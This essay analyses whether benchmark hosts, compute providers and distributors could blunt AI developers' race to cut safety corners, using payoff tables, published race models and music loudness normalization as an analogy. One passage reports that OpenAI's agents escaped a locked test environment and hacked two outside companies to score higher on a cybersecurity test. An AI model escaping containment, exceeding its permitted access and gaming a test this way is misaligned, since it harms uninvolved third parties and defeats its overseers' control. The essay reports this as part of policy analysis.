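# Can intermediaries neutralize races to the bottom among AI developers?

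## Competitive pressure on AI safety and the organizations in between

A race to the bottom is competition in which each party lowers a standard to gain on the others, leaving all of them worse off than if none had. Lawyers and economists have long used the phrase for governments that loosen labor or environmental rules to attract business from their neighbors, who then loosen theirs. It now comes up often in debates about artificial intelligence. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete to build the most capable models, and a developer that puts less effort into safety can release sooner or sell more cheaply. Its rivals lose customers or fall behind unless they do the same, and once they have, no developer is ahead and every model on the market is more dangerous.

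Developers cannot easily resolve this competitive pressure among themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint safety testing and shared information could reduce the danger, but that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even where cooperation would clearly help. However, intermediaries already stand between developers and the public. These are organizations that developers must go through, or that judge them, on the way to users, money or computing power. If an intermediary could take away what a developer gains by neglecting safety, developers would no longer have a competitive reason to neglect it.

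### What developers can give up

Cutting corners means reducing safety testing, safeguards or disclosure to gain an advantage over rivals. Testing is an obvious place to cut because the most informative tests are slow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires automated tests for every covered model before release, but "deep dives" such as laboratory studies happen only when an internal advisory group asks for them. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models raise biological risks, and found that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. This delay gives a company in a hurry an excuse to skip them.

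Safeguards use computing power. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. Disclosure takes fewer resources, but it exposes a company to critics and competitors. Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with some passages blacked out, and a company under pressure could publish later or black out more.

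On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model (the first large stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". A six-week delay could therefore use up half of a company's lead.

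Employees at frontier developers describe the same bind. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure", and they wanted governments to create the option of slowing down. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

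The statement appeared shortly after OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training. By September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

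### Competitor clauses in the safety frameworks

Statements to the press are easy to make, so the rules that developers write for themselves are better evidence of competitive pressure. Two of the leading companies have made parts of those rules depend on what their rivals do.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the "High" capability level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A short section headed "Marginal risk" lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced a system this capable without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment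 does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove it, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

This clause has a real argument behind it, since someone who wants help with a weapon will go to the unguarded model, and OpenAI's strictness then burdens its own customers while preventing little harm. But the conditions let OpenAI lower its standard to just above the careless rival's, however low that is, and the test of overall risk gets easier to pass the more harm the rival's model already makes possible. If every other developer adopted the same clause, one careless company could lower all their standards to just above its own, and each could still truthfully say that it was stricter than the worst.

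When OpenAI's advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it also takes into account the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the public evidence about those companies' safeguards. The special conditions for adjusting requirements do not apply to this judgment.

A day after OpenAI published the framework, Fortune (2025) reported objections to the clause from critics including Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The clause still appears to be in force. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still linked to its April 2025 announcement in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, when it rated a new model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement by early December.

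Anthropic began from the opposite position, with a promise that did not depend on anyone else. As PC Gamer quoted its original policy of September 2023, the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever capability outran the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, in effect since February 24, dropped that promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

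Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which no party can secure a shared good by acting alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive told TIME, in words that Semafor repeated, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

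Competition only partly explains why Anthropic dropped its pledge. In its announcement of the new version, the company admitted that it was hard to tell whether its models had crossed its capability thresholds. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And some of the stricter safeguards looked impossible for one company to build, since the research organization RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". These problems would have made the pledge harder to keep even without competitors, so the episode is weaker evidence of a race than the dropped pledge alone would suggest.

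Anthropic's replacement for the promise shows more clearly how its commitments depend on its rivals. An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their standard, delaying development if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay. The list does not cover a close race against a careless competitor, the situation in which a race to the bottom would begin.

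None of the changes listed in Anthropic's version history (2026), which runs through version 3.3 of May 26, restores the old commitment. Version 3.1 only makes explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The further changes listed in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concern thresholds, reporting dates, redactions and governance. In June, the company had extended its reasoning to the whole field. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that a pause by one developer would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

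Both companies' clauses also depend on information about rivals that may be hard to get. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival lacks safeguards, and Anthropic needs strong evidence that its rivals have them. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation applies. A developer that cannot see what its competitors are doing has to guess, and competitive pressure gives it a reason to assume they are careless.

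### Does the market already reward safety?

Some observers doubt that competition erodes safety so steadily. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" already hold wherever AI performs highly consequential tasks. They give the example of self-driving cars, where better technology allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the technology. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, went through a similar loop in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much companies could expand testing from one round to the next.

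In a market like that, a company gains little by cutting corners. If its cars crash, it loses riders and the permission to gather the data it needs for the next round. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a less dramatic case in hospitals. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had looked accurate in the software company's own validation, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A buyer can notice such a failure and switch to another vendor.

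The argument is strongest where the person at risk is also the customer, or where a regulator backs the customer. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation often enforces the speed limits, so not all of the discipline they describe comes from the market. The argument applies less well to a frontier developer's work, because customers cannot punish a developer for dangers they neither bear nor see. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke out during a test, not while serving customers, and they harmed outside companies that had no say in how OpenAI ran the test.

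A developer can also profit from a reputation for care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks this "race to the top" works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. There is some support for this in the fact that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, though the claim that Anthropic's framework influenced theirs comes from Anthropic itself.

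*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which began trading in November 2026, rose about 7 percent at the opening after Amodei announced the six-week delay of its next model. He had also said that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. The cost of these measures did not drive investors away, but one morning's price cannot show that they valued caution. Rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated all weekend, and investors may simply have taken its ability to wait as a sign that it was ahead of its competitors.

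Reputation also has a weakness where outsiders cannot tell real care from its appearance, because the market then rewards the appearance and a developer can save the cost of real care. Readers of the forum LessWrong spotted this problem within hours in the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an insider would expose it, but neither could check.

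Developers also don't act as if the reputational benefits of safety fully make up for its competitive disadvantages. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", though he argues that his race to the top is a powerful answer to it. He also acknowledges that this approach works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the field. On the day of his announcement, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards for all developers. It said that its own pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to a summary on ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The market therefore rewards some safety measures, mainly those that buyers, recruits and investors can see, and the rest depend on the developer's conscience.

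### The organizations in between

Anthropic's policy suggests that, until governments act, independent bodies such as auditors and standards organizations might review developers' safety arguments and enforce their quality through voluntary arrangements. Developers can refuse such arrangements, but they do depend, to varying degrees, on three kinds of organization they already do business with.

Benchmark hosts rank AI models using tests or votes and publish the results. At LMArena, for instance, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a public ranking. A benchmark host controls reputation by deciding which qualities count toward a high rank, and therefore which improvements a developer can advertise.

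Compute providers rent out the computing power that developers use to train or run their models. Amazon Web Services, which rents data-center capacity to Anthropic and many others, is one of the largest. These companies control an input that every frontier developer needs, and they could attach conditions to it long before a model is released.

Distributors put models or apps in front of users. Hugging Face, for example, runs a hub where anyone can download openly released models. App stores distribute apps, and cloud companies offer models through their catalogs. Distributors control developers' access to users because they can refuse a product or decide how prominently to show it.

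Each kind of control could in principle weaken the incentive to race. Streaming services already do this in music by turning down loud recordings at playback, so loudness no longer makes a song stand out. But an intermediary has customers and rivals of its own, and it may earn more from a fast race than from a careful one. Which of these organizations could make cutting corners unprofitable?

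## How an intermediary can change the payoffs

Whether an intermediary can neutralize a race to the bottom depends on how much a developer gains by cutting corners and how much of that gain the intermediary can affect. Suppose two developers share a market worth $10 billion a year. If they behave alike, customers have no reason to prefer either one, and each sells $5 billion. If only one cuts corners, its model comes out sooner or costs less, so it sells $7 billion and its careful rival sells $3 billion. Cutting corners also costs a developer $1 billion, for example in accidents it has to pay for or researchers who leave.

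A payoff is what a competitor gains or loses from a choice, given what the others choose. Here it is a developer's sales, minus 1 if the developer cuts corners:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 5 | 3 |
| Developer cuts corners | 6 | 4 |

A developer earns 1 more by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so cutting corners is what game theorists call a dominant choice. Both developers therefore cut corners and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had been careful. Promising to be careful would not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would still earn more by breaking its promise. An intermediary can try to change the payoffs in the table.

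### Canceling the advantage

A neutralizing rule admits everyone but cancels the advantage gained from racing to the bottom. Streaming services apply such a rule when they turn down loud recordings. A leaderboard for AI models could do something similar by subtracting any points a model gained because it lacked safeguards.

Such a rule rarely reaches the whole advantage. Some customers buy elsewhere, so the rule applies only to a share k of the market, called its coverage. The intermediary also has to measure the advantage before it can cancel it, and it may detect only a part, the captured share q. The rule then removes a fraction kq of the advantage. If g is the amount of sales a developer wins by cutting corners, and c is what cutting corners costs it privately, its net gain is

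g(1 − kq) − c.

In the example g is 2, because cutting corners raises sales from 5 to 7 against a careful rival and from 3 to 5 against a careless one, and c is 1. Care pays better once the net gain falls below zero, which happens when

kq > 1 − c/g.

With these numbers the threshold is one half.

Suppose the intermediary covers 80 percent of the market. If it detects the whole advantage, the net gain from cutting corners is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6. A developer that cut corners alone would earn 4.4 instead of 5, so the race ends. If the intermediary detects only half of the advantage, the rule removes 40 percent of it, but the net gain is still 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so both developers keep cutting corners and earn 4 each. Even if it covered the entire market, an intermediary that detected half of the advantage would only just reach the threshold.

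The threshold for kq rises with the size of the prize. If the only developer to cut corners takes an entire market worth 20, g is 10 and kq has to exceed 0.9. An intermediary that covered 95 percent of the market and detected 95 percent of the advantage would barely exceed that threshold. A race in which the first developer to finish takes most of the prize is therefore much harder to neutralize than ordinary competition for customers.

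The private cost c matters too, because a neutralizing rule removes the reward for cutting corners without rewarding care. If c is zero, even a perfect rule leaves a developer indifferent, and one that has already dropped its tests has no reason to bring them back, much as records stayed loud after normalization. The private cost could even be negative, if a developer saves more on safety work, such as the extra computing that OpenAI's monitoring requires, than it expects to lose through accidents. In that case, no neutralizing rule can make care the more profitable choice. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safe developers also bear a cost that unsafe ones avoid, and move more slowly, while unsafe developers run a personal risk of disaster.

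In some markets, companies do lose substantially from their own safety failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the travel agency's reputation suffers. In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. But the developer may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so its encouraging result applies mainly to everyday failures that embarrass a company in front of its customers.

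### Shutting out the careless

An admission rule shuts out any developer that falls below a standard. In the original market worth 10, a developer that cuts corners then loses the covered part of the market, all of which goes to a careful rival if there is one. Against a careful rival, it keeps its advantage only in the uncovered part and earns 7(1 − k) − 1, which is less than the 5 it would earn by being careful once coverage k exceeds 1/7, or about 14 percent. If the rival also cuts corners, being careful is the better choice at even lower coverage, because the only careful developer would have the covered market to itself, so being careful is the dominant strategy above 1/7.

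A neutralizing rule with perfect detection would have to cover half the market to deter corner-cutting to the same degree. Exclusion needs far less coverage because it takes away everything the developer would have sold through the intermediary, including sales it would have made without cutting corners. At full coverage, a lone developer that cut corners would lose sales of 7 under exclusion but only 2 under neutralization, and either loss would have to outweigh a net gain of 1. Even if the intermediary caught only half of the developers that cut corners, exclusion would need to cover just 2/7 of the market, which is less than neutralization needs with perfect detection. In the winner-takes-all market worth 20, exclusion with perfect detection needs 45 percent coverage and neutralization needs 90 percent.

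Exclusion is harder on the intermediary, though. If one developer cuts corners, the intermediary loses nothing, because it can still sell the careful developer's model. If both do, it has nothing to sell. A store that covers 80 percent of the market and keeps a tenth of the sales would then earn 0.8 by admitting both developers and nothing by enforcing its standard. Its customers might also move to a store with no standard, so it has a strong incentive to relent.

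The payoffs depend on how the store relents. If it suspends its rule only for as long as nobody complies, taking care is still the better choice above the same threshold of 1/7, because the first developer to comply takes the whole covered market from its rival. If the store gives up the standard for good, the payoffs return to those in the original table. The store may also struggle to exclude a developer whose model is so popular that customers would leave with it, whereas the example assumes that they would switch to the careful rival.

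A strict standard can also drive out developers that would have been willing to invest something in safety. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, but a strict minimum lowers everyone's profits and might make the model provider leave the market. An intermediary that set a similar minimum would run the same risk, and would also lose the provider's business if the provider left.

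### Leaving the decision to buyers

With a public rating, the intermediary reports which developers are careful, and buyers decide how to respond. Suppose that when only one developer cuts corners, the rating leads buyers to move sales worth x from that developer to its careful rival. The developer that cuts corners then earns 6 − x and the careful one earns 3 + x. A developer earns more by being careful, whatever its rival does, only if x is more than 1, a tenth of the whole market. More generally, buyers have to move sales worth more than g − c, which is 9 out of 20 in the winner-takes-all market.

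Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that consumers can't directly evaluate the safety of complex AI models, just as they can't evaluate aviation software, so they can't adjust what they are willing to pay to reflect it. A rating could give them the information they need, but it would do less about dangers to people other than the customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

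The next table compares the rules, assuming 80 percent coverage for the neutralizing and admission rules and a rating that moves sales worth 2.

| | Both careful | Cuts corners alone | Careful alone | Both cut corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Neutralizing rule, all of the advantage detected | 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Neutralizing rule, half of the advantage detected | 5 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 4 |
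| Admission rule | 5 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Public rating | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, identified five factors that make cooperation in such a game more likely. A developer is more likely to be careful if it trusts others to be careful too, if everyone gains a lot when all are careful, if it would lose little by being careful while others cut corners, if it would gain little by cutting corners while others are careful, and if everyone loses a lot when all cut corners.

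In the original example, trust alone cannot help. If a developer believes its rival will be careful with probability p, it expects 5p + 3(1 − p) from care and 6p + 4(1 − p) from cutting corners, which is always 1 more. A neutralizing rule or a rating changes the payoffs of acting alone. An admission rule changes them much more and also makes it worse for developers if all of them cut corners. Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't generally race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market forces have made them bear more of the costs of unsafe products themselves.

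### Races in the published models

The example treats care as all or nothing. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can choose any level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a high μ means skill matters more than risk-taking. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

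In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to the team, so it expects to gain εse/μ. But it had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at

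s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and the highest enmity, e = 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, which means an even chance of disaster. Five teams settle on one fifth. If enmity between two teams falls to one half, both return to complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include an intermediary, but one can be added to their formula. If a neutralizing rule cancels a fraction kq of what a team gains in score by lowering its safety, the formula becomes s = μ/(en(1 − kq)). At the highest enmity and μ = 1, two teams return to complete safety when kq reaches one half, which happens to match the threshold in the first example. For five teams, kq must reach four fifths. The rule still helps below those thresholds. If it cancels a quarter of the gain, for example, two teams raise their safety from one half to two thirds. A weak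 neutralizing rule may therefore be worth having where developers can choose how much testing to do, even though it achieved nothing when they could only be careful or careless.

Public information can instead increase the risk. With the same two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when each team learns its own capability, and it is also two thirds when everyone's capability is public. When capabilities are public, the leading team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead over the second team allows. An intermediary that ranks models by capability shows developers the size of that lead.

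Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this danger depends on how decisive a small lead is. They model countries racing to build a military technology, where luck can let a weaker country win. When capabilities are public, countries that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect dominates only when small leads nearly decide the race. In less decisive races, everyone is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private. A capability ranking is therefore most likely to do harm where a slight lead is worth a great deal, which is also where a neutralizing rule has the largest advantage to cancel.

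In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) come closest to recommending a neutralizing rule. In their model, two companies decide whether to release an AI system now or test it further. The first to release gains a larger market share, which can push both to release early even if they would jointly earn more by waiting. Choi and colleagues propose first using liability rules to align the companies' joint interest with society's, then reducing both the advantage of moving first and the similarity between the companies' technologies.

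They doubt that policymakers have good tools for reducing the first-mover advantage, especially when fear of missing out also drives early releases, and they suggest that direct regulation may be necessary. Intermediaries may be better placed, because a company that controls rankings or shelf space influences how much being first is worth. But if testing before release is unreliable, companies in the model may all wait for a rival to try the technology on the public, even when they would jointly do better by releasing it. An intermediary that removed the whole reward for being first could make such waiting more common.

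### Repeated rounds, more developers and harm to others

Real developers release one model after another, so they can respond to what a rival did last time. Suppose that in the original example each developer starts out careful but cuts corners forever once the other does. Cutting corners alone then gains a developer an extra 1 immediately but loses it 1 in every later round. Staying careful is better if the chance of another round is always greater than one half. Under the neutralizing rule that detected only half of the advantage, the immediate gain is 0.2, and staying careful is better if that chance is greater than one sixth. A rule too weak to prevent corner-cutting in a single round can therefore make it easier for developers to keep each other careful over repeated rounds, provided they can see what the others are doing.

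*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a continuous version of this problem, in which two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. If capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster may end both companies' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, the companies may either race or hold back together, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. Restraint is harder if companies can hide their internal capabilities until release, because a company that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds. An intermediary could therefore help by making capabilities visible sooner, without canceling or excluding anything. This view of information is more favorable than Armstrong's because the companies in this model can react to each other.

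More visibility doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines two companies that would each prefer to stop if the other did but don't fully trust the other to be rational. When companies can detect each other's actions quickly, each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in transparency can therefore make it impossible for both to stop immediately, while a larger improvement makes it possible again.

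People in experiments also respond to each other more than to the risk itself. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves paid more but increased a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The 90 percent group did not play significantly more safely than the 60 percent group. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind took more risks than those who were ahead.

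In the formula for the neutralizing rule, raising the private cost by 1 has the same effect as reducing the advantage by 1. The experiment suggests that people may not treat the two alike, and canceling the advantage may work better than threatening developers with larger losses. The evidence is indirect because the patterns about opponents and falling behind came from exploratory analyses, and the experimenters never varied the competition itself.

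The pressure to race grows with the number of developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of companies, all of them race even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. However, more developers would also make an admission rule easier to sustain, because the intermediary needs only one compliant developer to have something to sell.

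The payoffs in the example also include only the developers' own money. If a model endangers people who neither build nor buy it, the private cost of 1 may be a small part of the damage, and two developers that satisfy an intermediary may still be too careless for everyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for profits, the danger that each developer creates for others, and the contest for a larger share. A neutralizing rule acts on the contest, but a developer with no rivals could still take more risk than the public would accept.

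Finally, developers act on what they expect to gain by cutting corners, and they may be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A developer that expected to gain 10 by cutting corners, but would really gain only 2, could ignore a neutralizing rule that removed 80 percent of the advantage, even if the rule made cutting corners unprofitable. It would also keep cutting corners if it underestimated how much the intermediary could detect. An intermediary could correct that underestimate by publishing how much it deducts and from whom.

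## How loudness normalization works

Loudness normalization adjusts playback volume so that all recordings sound about equally loud on average. Music streaming services use it to neutralize competition among record makers, who had spent decades trying to make their records louder than each other's. Television broadcasters use the same loudness measurements to control loud commercials.

### Why records got louder

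When people hear two versions of a recording one after the other, they tend to prefer the slightly louder one, often without realizing that only the volume differs. People hear bass and treble better at higher volumes, so the louder version seems fuller. A loud record also stands out wherever listeners don't control the volume. In the 1940s, jukebox owners often left their machines at a fixed setting, and a loud single caught the attention of the whole bar. From the 1950s, producers asked for loud singles to impress the program directors who picked songs for radio stations.

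Vinyl put a physical limit on this competition, because a groove that swings too widely can make the needle skip. Digital audio has an exact limit. A compact disc stores a sound wave as a series of numbers, and engineers call the largest possible number full scale, or 0 decibels (dB). Quieter sounds have negative values. Once a recording's highest peak reaches 0 dB, engineers can't make it louder simply by turning it up.

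However, the ear judges loudness mainly by a sound's average level and much less by its briefest peaks, so an engineer can make a recording louder by raising the average without pushing the peaks past the ceiling. The usual tool is a compressor, which turns down only the loud moments. Suppose an engineer sets one to reduce every 4 dB above a threshold of −12 dB to 1 dB. A drum hit at 0 dB is 12 dB above the threshold, so the compressor reduces it to 3 dB above the threshold, or −9 dB. The engineer can now turn the whole recording up by 9 dB. The drum hit returns to 0 dB, but a guitar that was at −20 dB rises to −11 dB. The drum is now only 11 dB stronger than the guitar, down from 20 dB.

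A limiter is an extreme compressor that lets almost nothing past its threshold. Digital limiters that look ahead to catch each peak became widely available in the mid-1990s. An engineer who wants still more volume can push the signal past the maximum level, which cuts off the tops of the wave. This is called clipping, and it adds distortion.

These techniques reduce short-term dynamics, the contrast between a drum hit and the sounds around it. Turning the volume back down does not restore the contrast, according to an article in The Conversation. Earl Vickers, an audio engineer, gives Chris Isaak's song "Wicked Game" as an example. On a common scale of dynamic range, the version on a 1989 album scores 13 and the one on a 2006 compilation scores 7. In the later version, Vickers hears a crunch where the bass clips, especially on the word "fall".

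*The Loudness War* (Vickers, 2010) uses game theory to analyze this competition, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma between AI developers. A loud record stands out among quiet ones, and a quiet record seems weak among loud ones, so each record company wants its records to be loud whatever the others do. When every record is loud, none stands out and all sound worse. The Conversation calls this a "race to the bottom" driven by each company's fear that listeners will tune out quiet recordings. It adds that some artists, such as the Beatles, are famous enough to opt out.

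Vickers also presented evidence against the assumptions that louder records sell better and that listeners clearly prefer them. A preference in a side-by-side comparison may not matter much to someone at home, who can adjust the volume and rarely hears two versions in a row. If he was right, record companies were sacrificing sound quality for almost no advantage. The race could continue anyway, as long as companies believed that louder records sold better.

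### Measuring how loud a recording sounds

Broadcasters and Spotify measure loudness with a method from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology. The current version is *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023), usually called BS.1770. The method has four steps.

The meter first filters the sound to imitate human hearing. One filter accounts for how the head affects sound, and another reduces the lowest frequencies. Engineers call this pair of filters K-weighting.

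Next, the meter calculates the average power of each channel, such as the left and right channels of a stereo recording. It squares every value of the filtered wave and takes the mean, z. It then adds the channels together and converts the sum to decibels:

L = −0.691 + 10 log₁₀(Σ Gᵢzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the mean square of channel i, and Gᵢ is its weight. The weight is 1 for the left, right and center channels and 1.41 for surround channels. The measurement excludes the separate channel for deep bass effects. The constant −0.691 cancels the filters' boost to a tone of about 1,000 hertz. The result is in LUFS, or loudness units relative to full scale, and values nearer zero are louder. LKFS, used in American documents, is the same unit. Turning a recording up by 1 dB raises its loudness by exactly 1 LUFS.

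To keep silences from lowering the average, the meter divides the recording into 400-millisecond blocks and discards the quiet ones. Each block overlaps the previous one by 75 percent, so a new block starts every tenth of a second. The meter applies the formula to each block and discards those below −70 LUFS, which are practically silent. It then subtracts 10 from the average loudness of the remaining blocks and discards those below this second threshold. Finally, it averages the power of the blocks that are left and puts the result into the formula.

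The second threshold matters for recordings that mix very loud and very quiet passages. Suppose half of a commercial is at −8 LUFS and the other half is at −25. The average power of the two halves corresponds to −10.9 LUFS, so the second threshold is −20.9. The meter ignores the quiet half and gives a reading of −8. Without this threshold, the reading would be −10.9, and an advertiser could make the loud half almost 3 dB louder than the target by adding a quiet half. The ITU introduced both thresholds in 2011, five years after it first published the method.

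The ITU chose the method by comparing meters with human listeners. In the first study, 97 people at five sites adjusted 96 broadcast clips until each sounded as loud as a recording of a woman speaking English. Researchers then tested ten commercial meters and two simple ones against the listeners' settings. One of the simple meters, which only filtered out low frequencies and averaged the power, did at least as well as any of the others. Its results correlated with the listeners' judgments at 0.982. The ITU later extended this meter to several channels and added the filter that accounts for the head's effect on sound.

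The method therefore captures most of what makes one ordinary recording sound louder than another. But according to Spotify's *Track not as loud as others?*, the meter can overestimate the loudness of a track that contains inaudible high frequencies. A speaker that boosts certain frequencies can also make some tracks sound louder than others with the same measurement. Even so, a recording's loudness is far easier to measure than a developer's care, because listeners can check the result within seconds and largely agree.

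### Delivery standards in television

Broadcasters used to match the peaks of different programs, so a heavily compressed commercial could stay within the permitted peak level and still sound much louder than the film it interrupted. The European Broadcasting Union's *Loudness normalisation and permitted maximum level of audio signals* (2023), a recommendation known as R 128, attributes most complaints from viewers and listeners to such differences in loudness. In 2010, R 128 replaced peak matching with a target of −23 LUFS for the average loudness of every program, including commercials.

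US broadcasters follow a similar standard, A/85, from the trade standards body ATSC. The latest version, *Techniques for Establishing and Maintaining Audio Loudness for Digital Television* (2026), has a usual target of −24 LUFS, with a tolerance of about 2 dB for differences in measurement. Advertisers could still compete on loudness within that tolerance by all aiming for its upper edge, so ATSC tells producers not to do that. The EBU similarly allows live programs to miss its target by 1 dB, but warns broadcasters not to let this become normal practice.

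The American standard measures programs and commercials differently. Viewers usually set the volume by the speech, so the meter measures only the dialogue in a film. If it measured the whole soundtrack, explosions would raise the measured loudness, the broadcaster would turn the film down, and the actors would sound too quiet next to the commercials. The meter measures the whole soundtrack of a commercial, so an advertiser who fills a movie trailer with explosions ends up with quieter dialogue.

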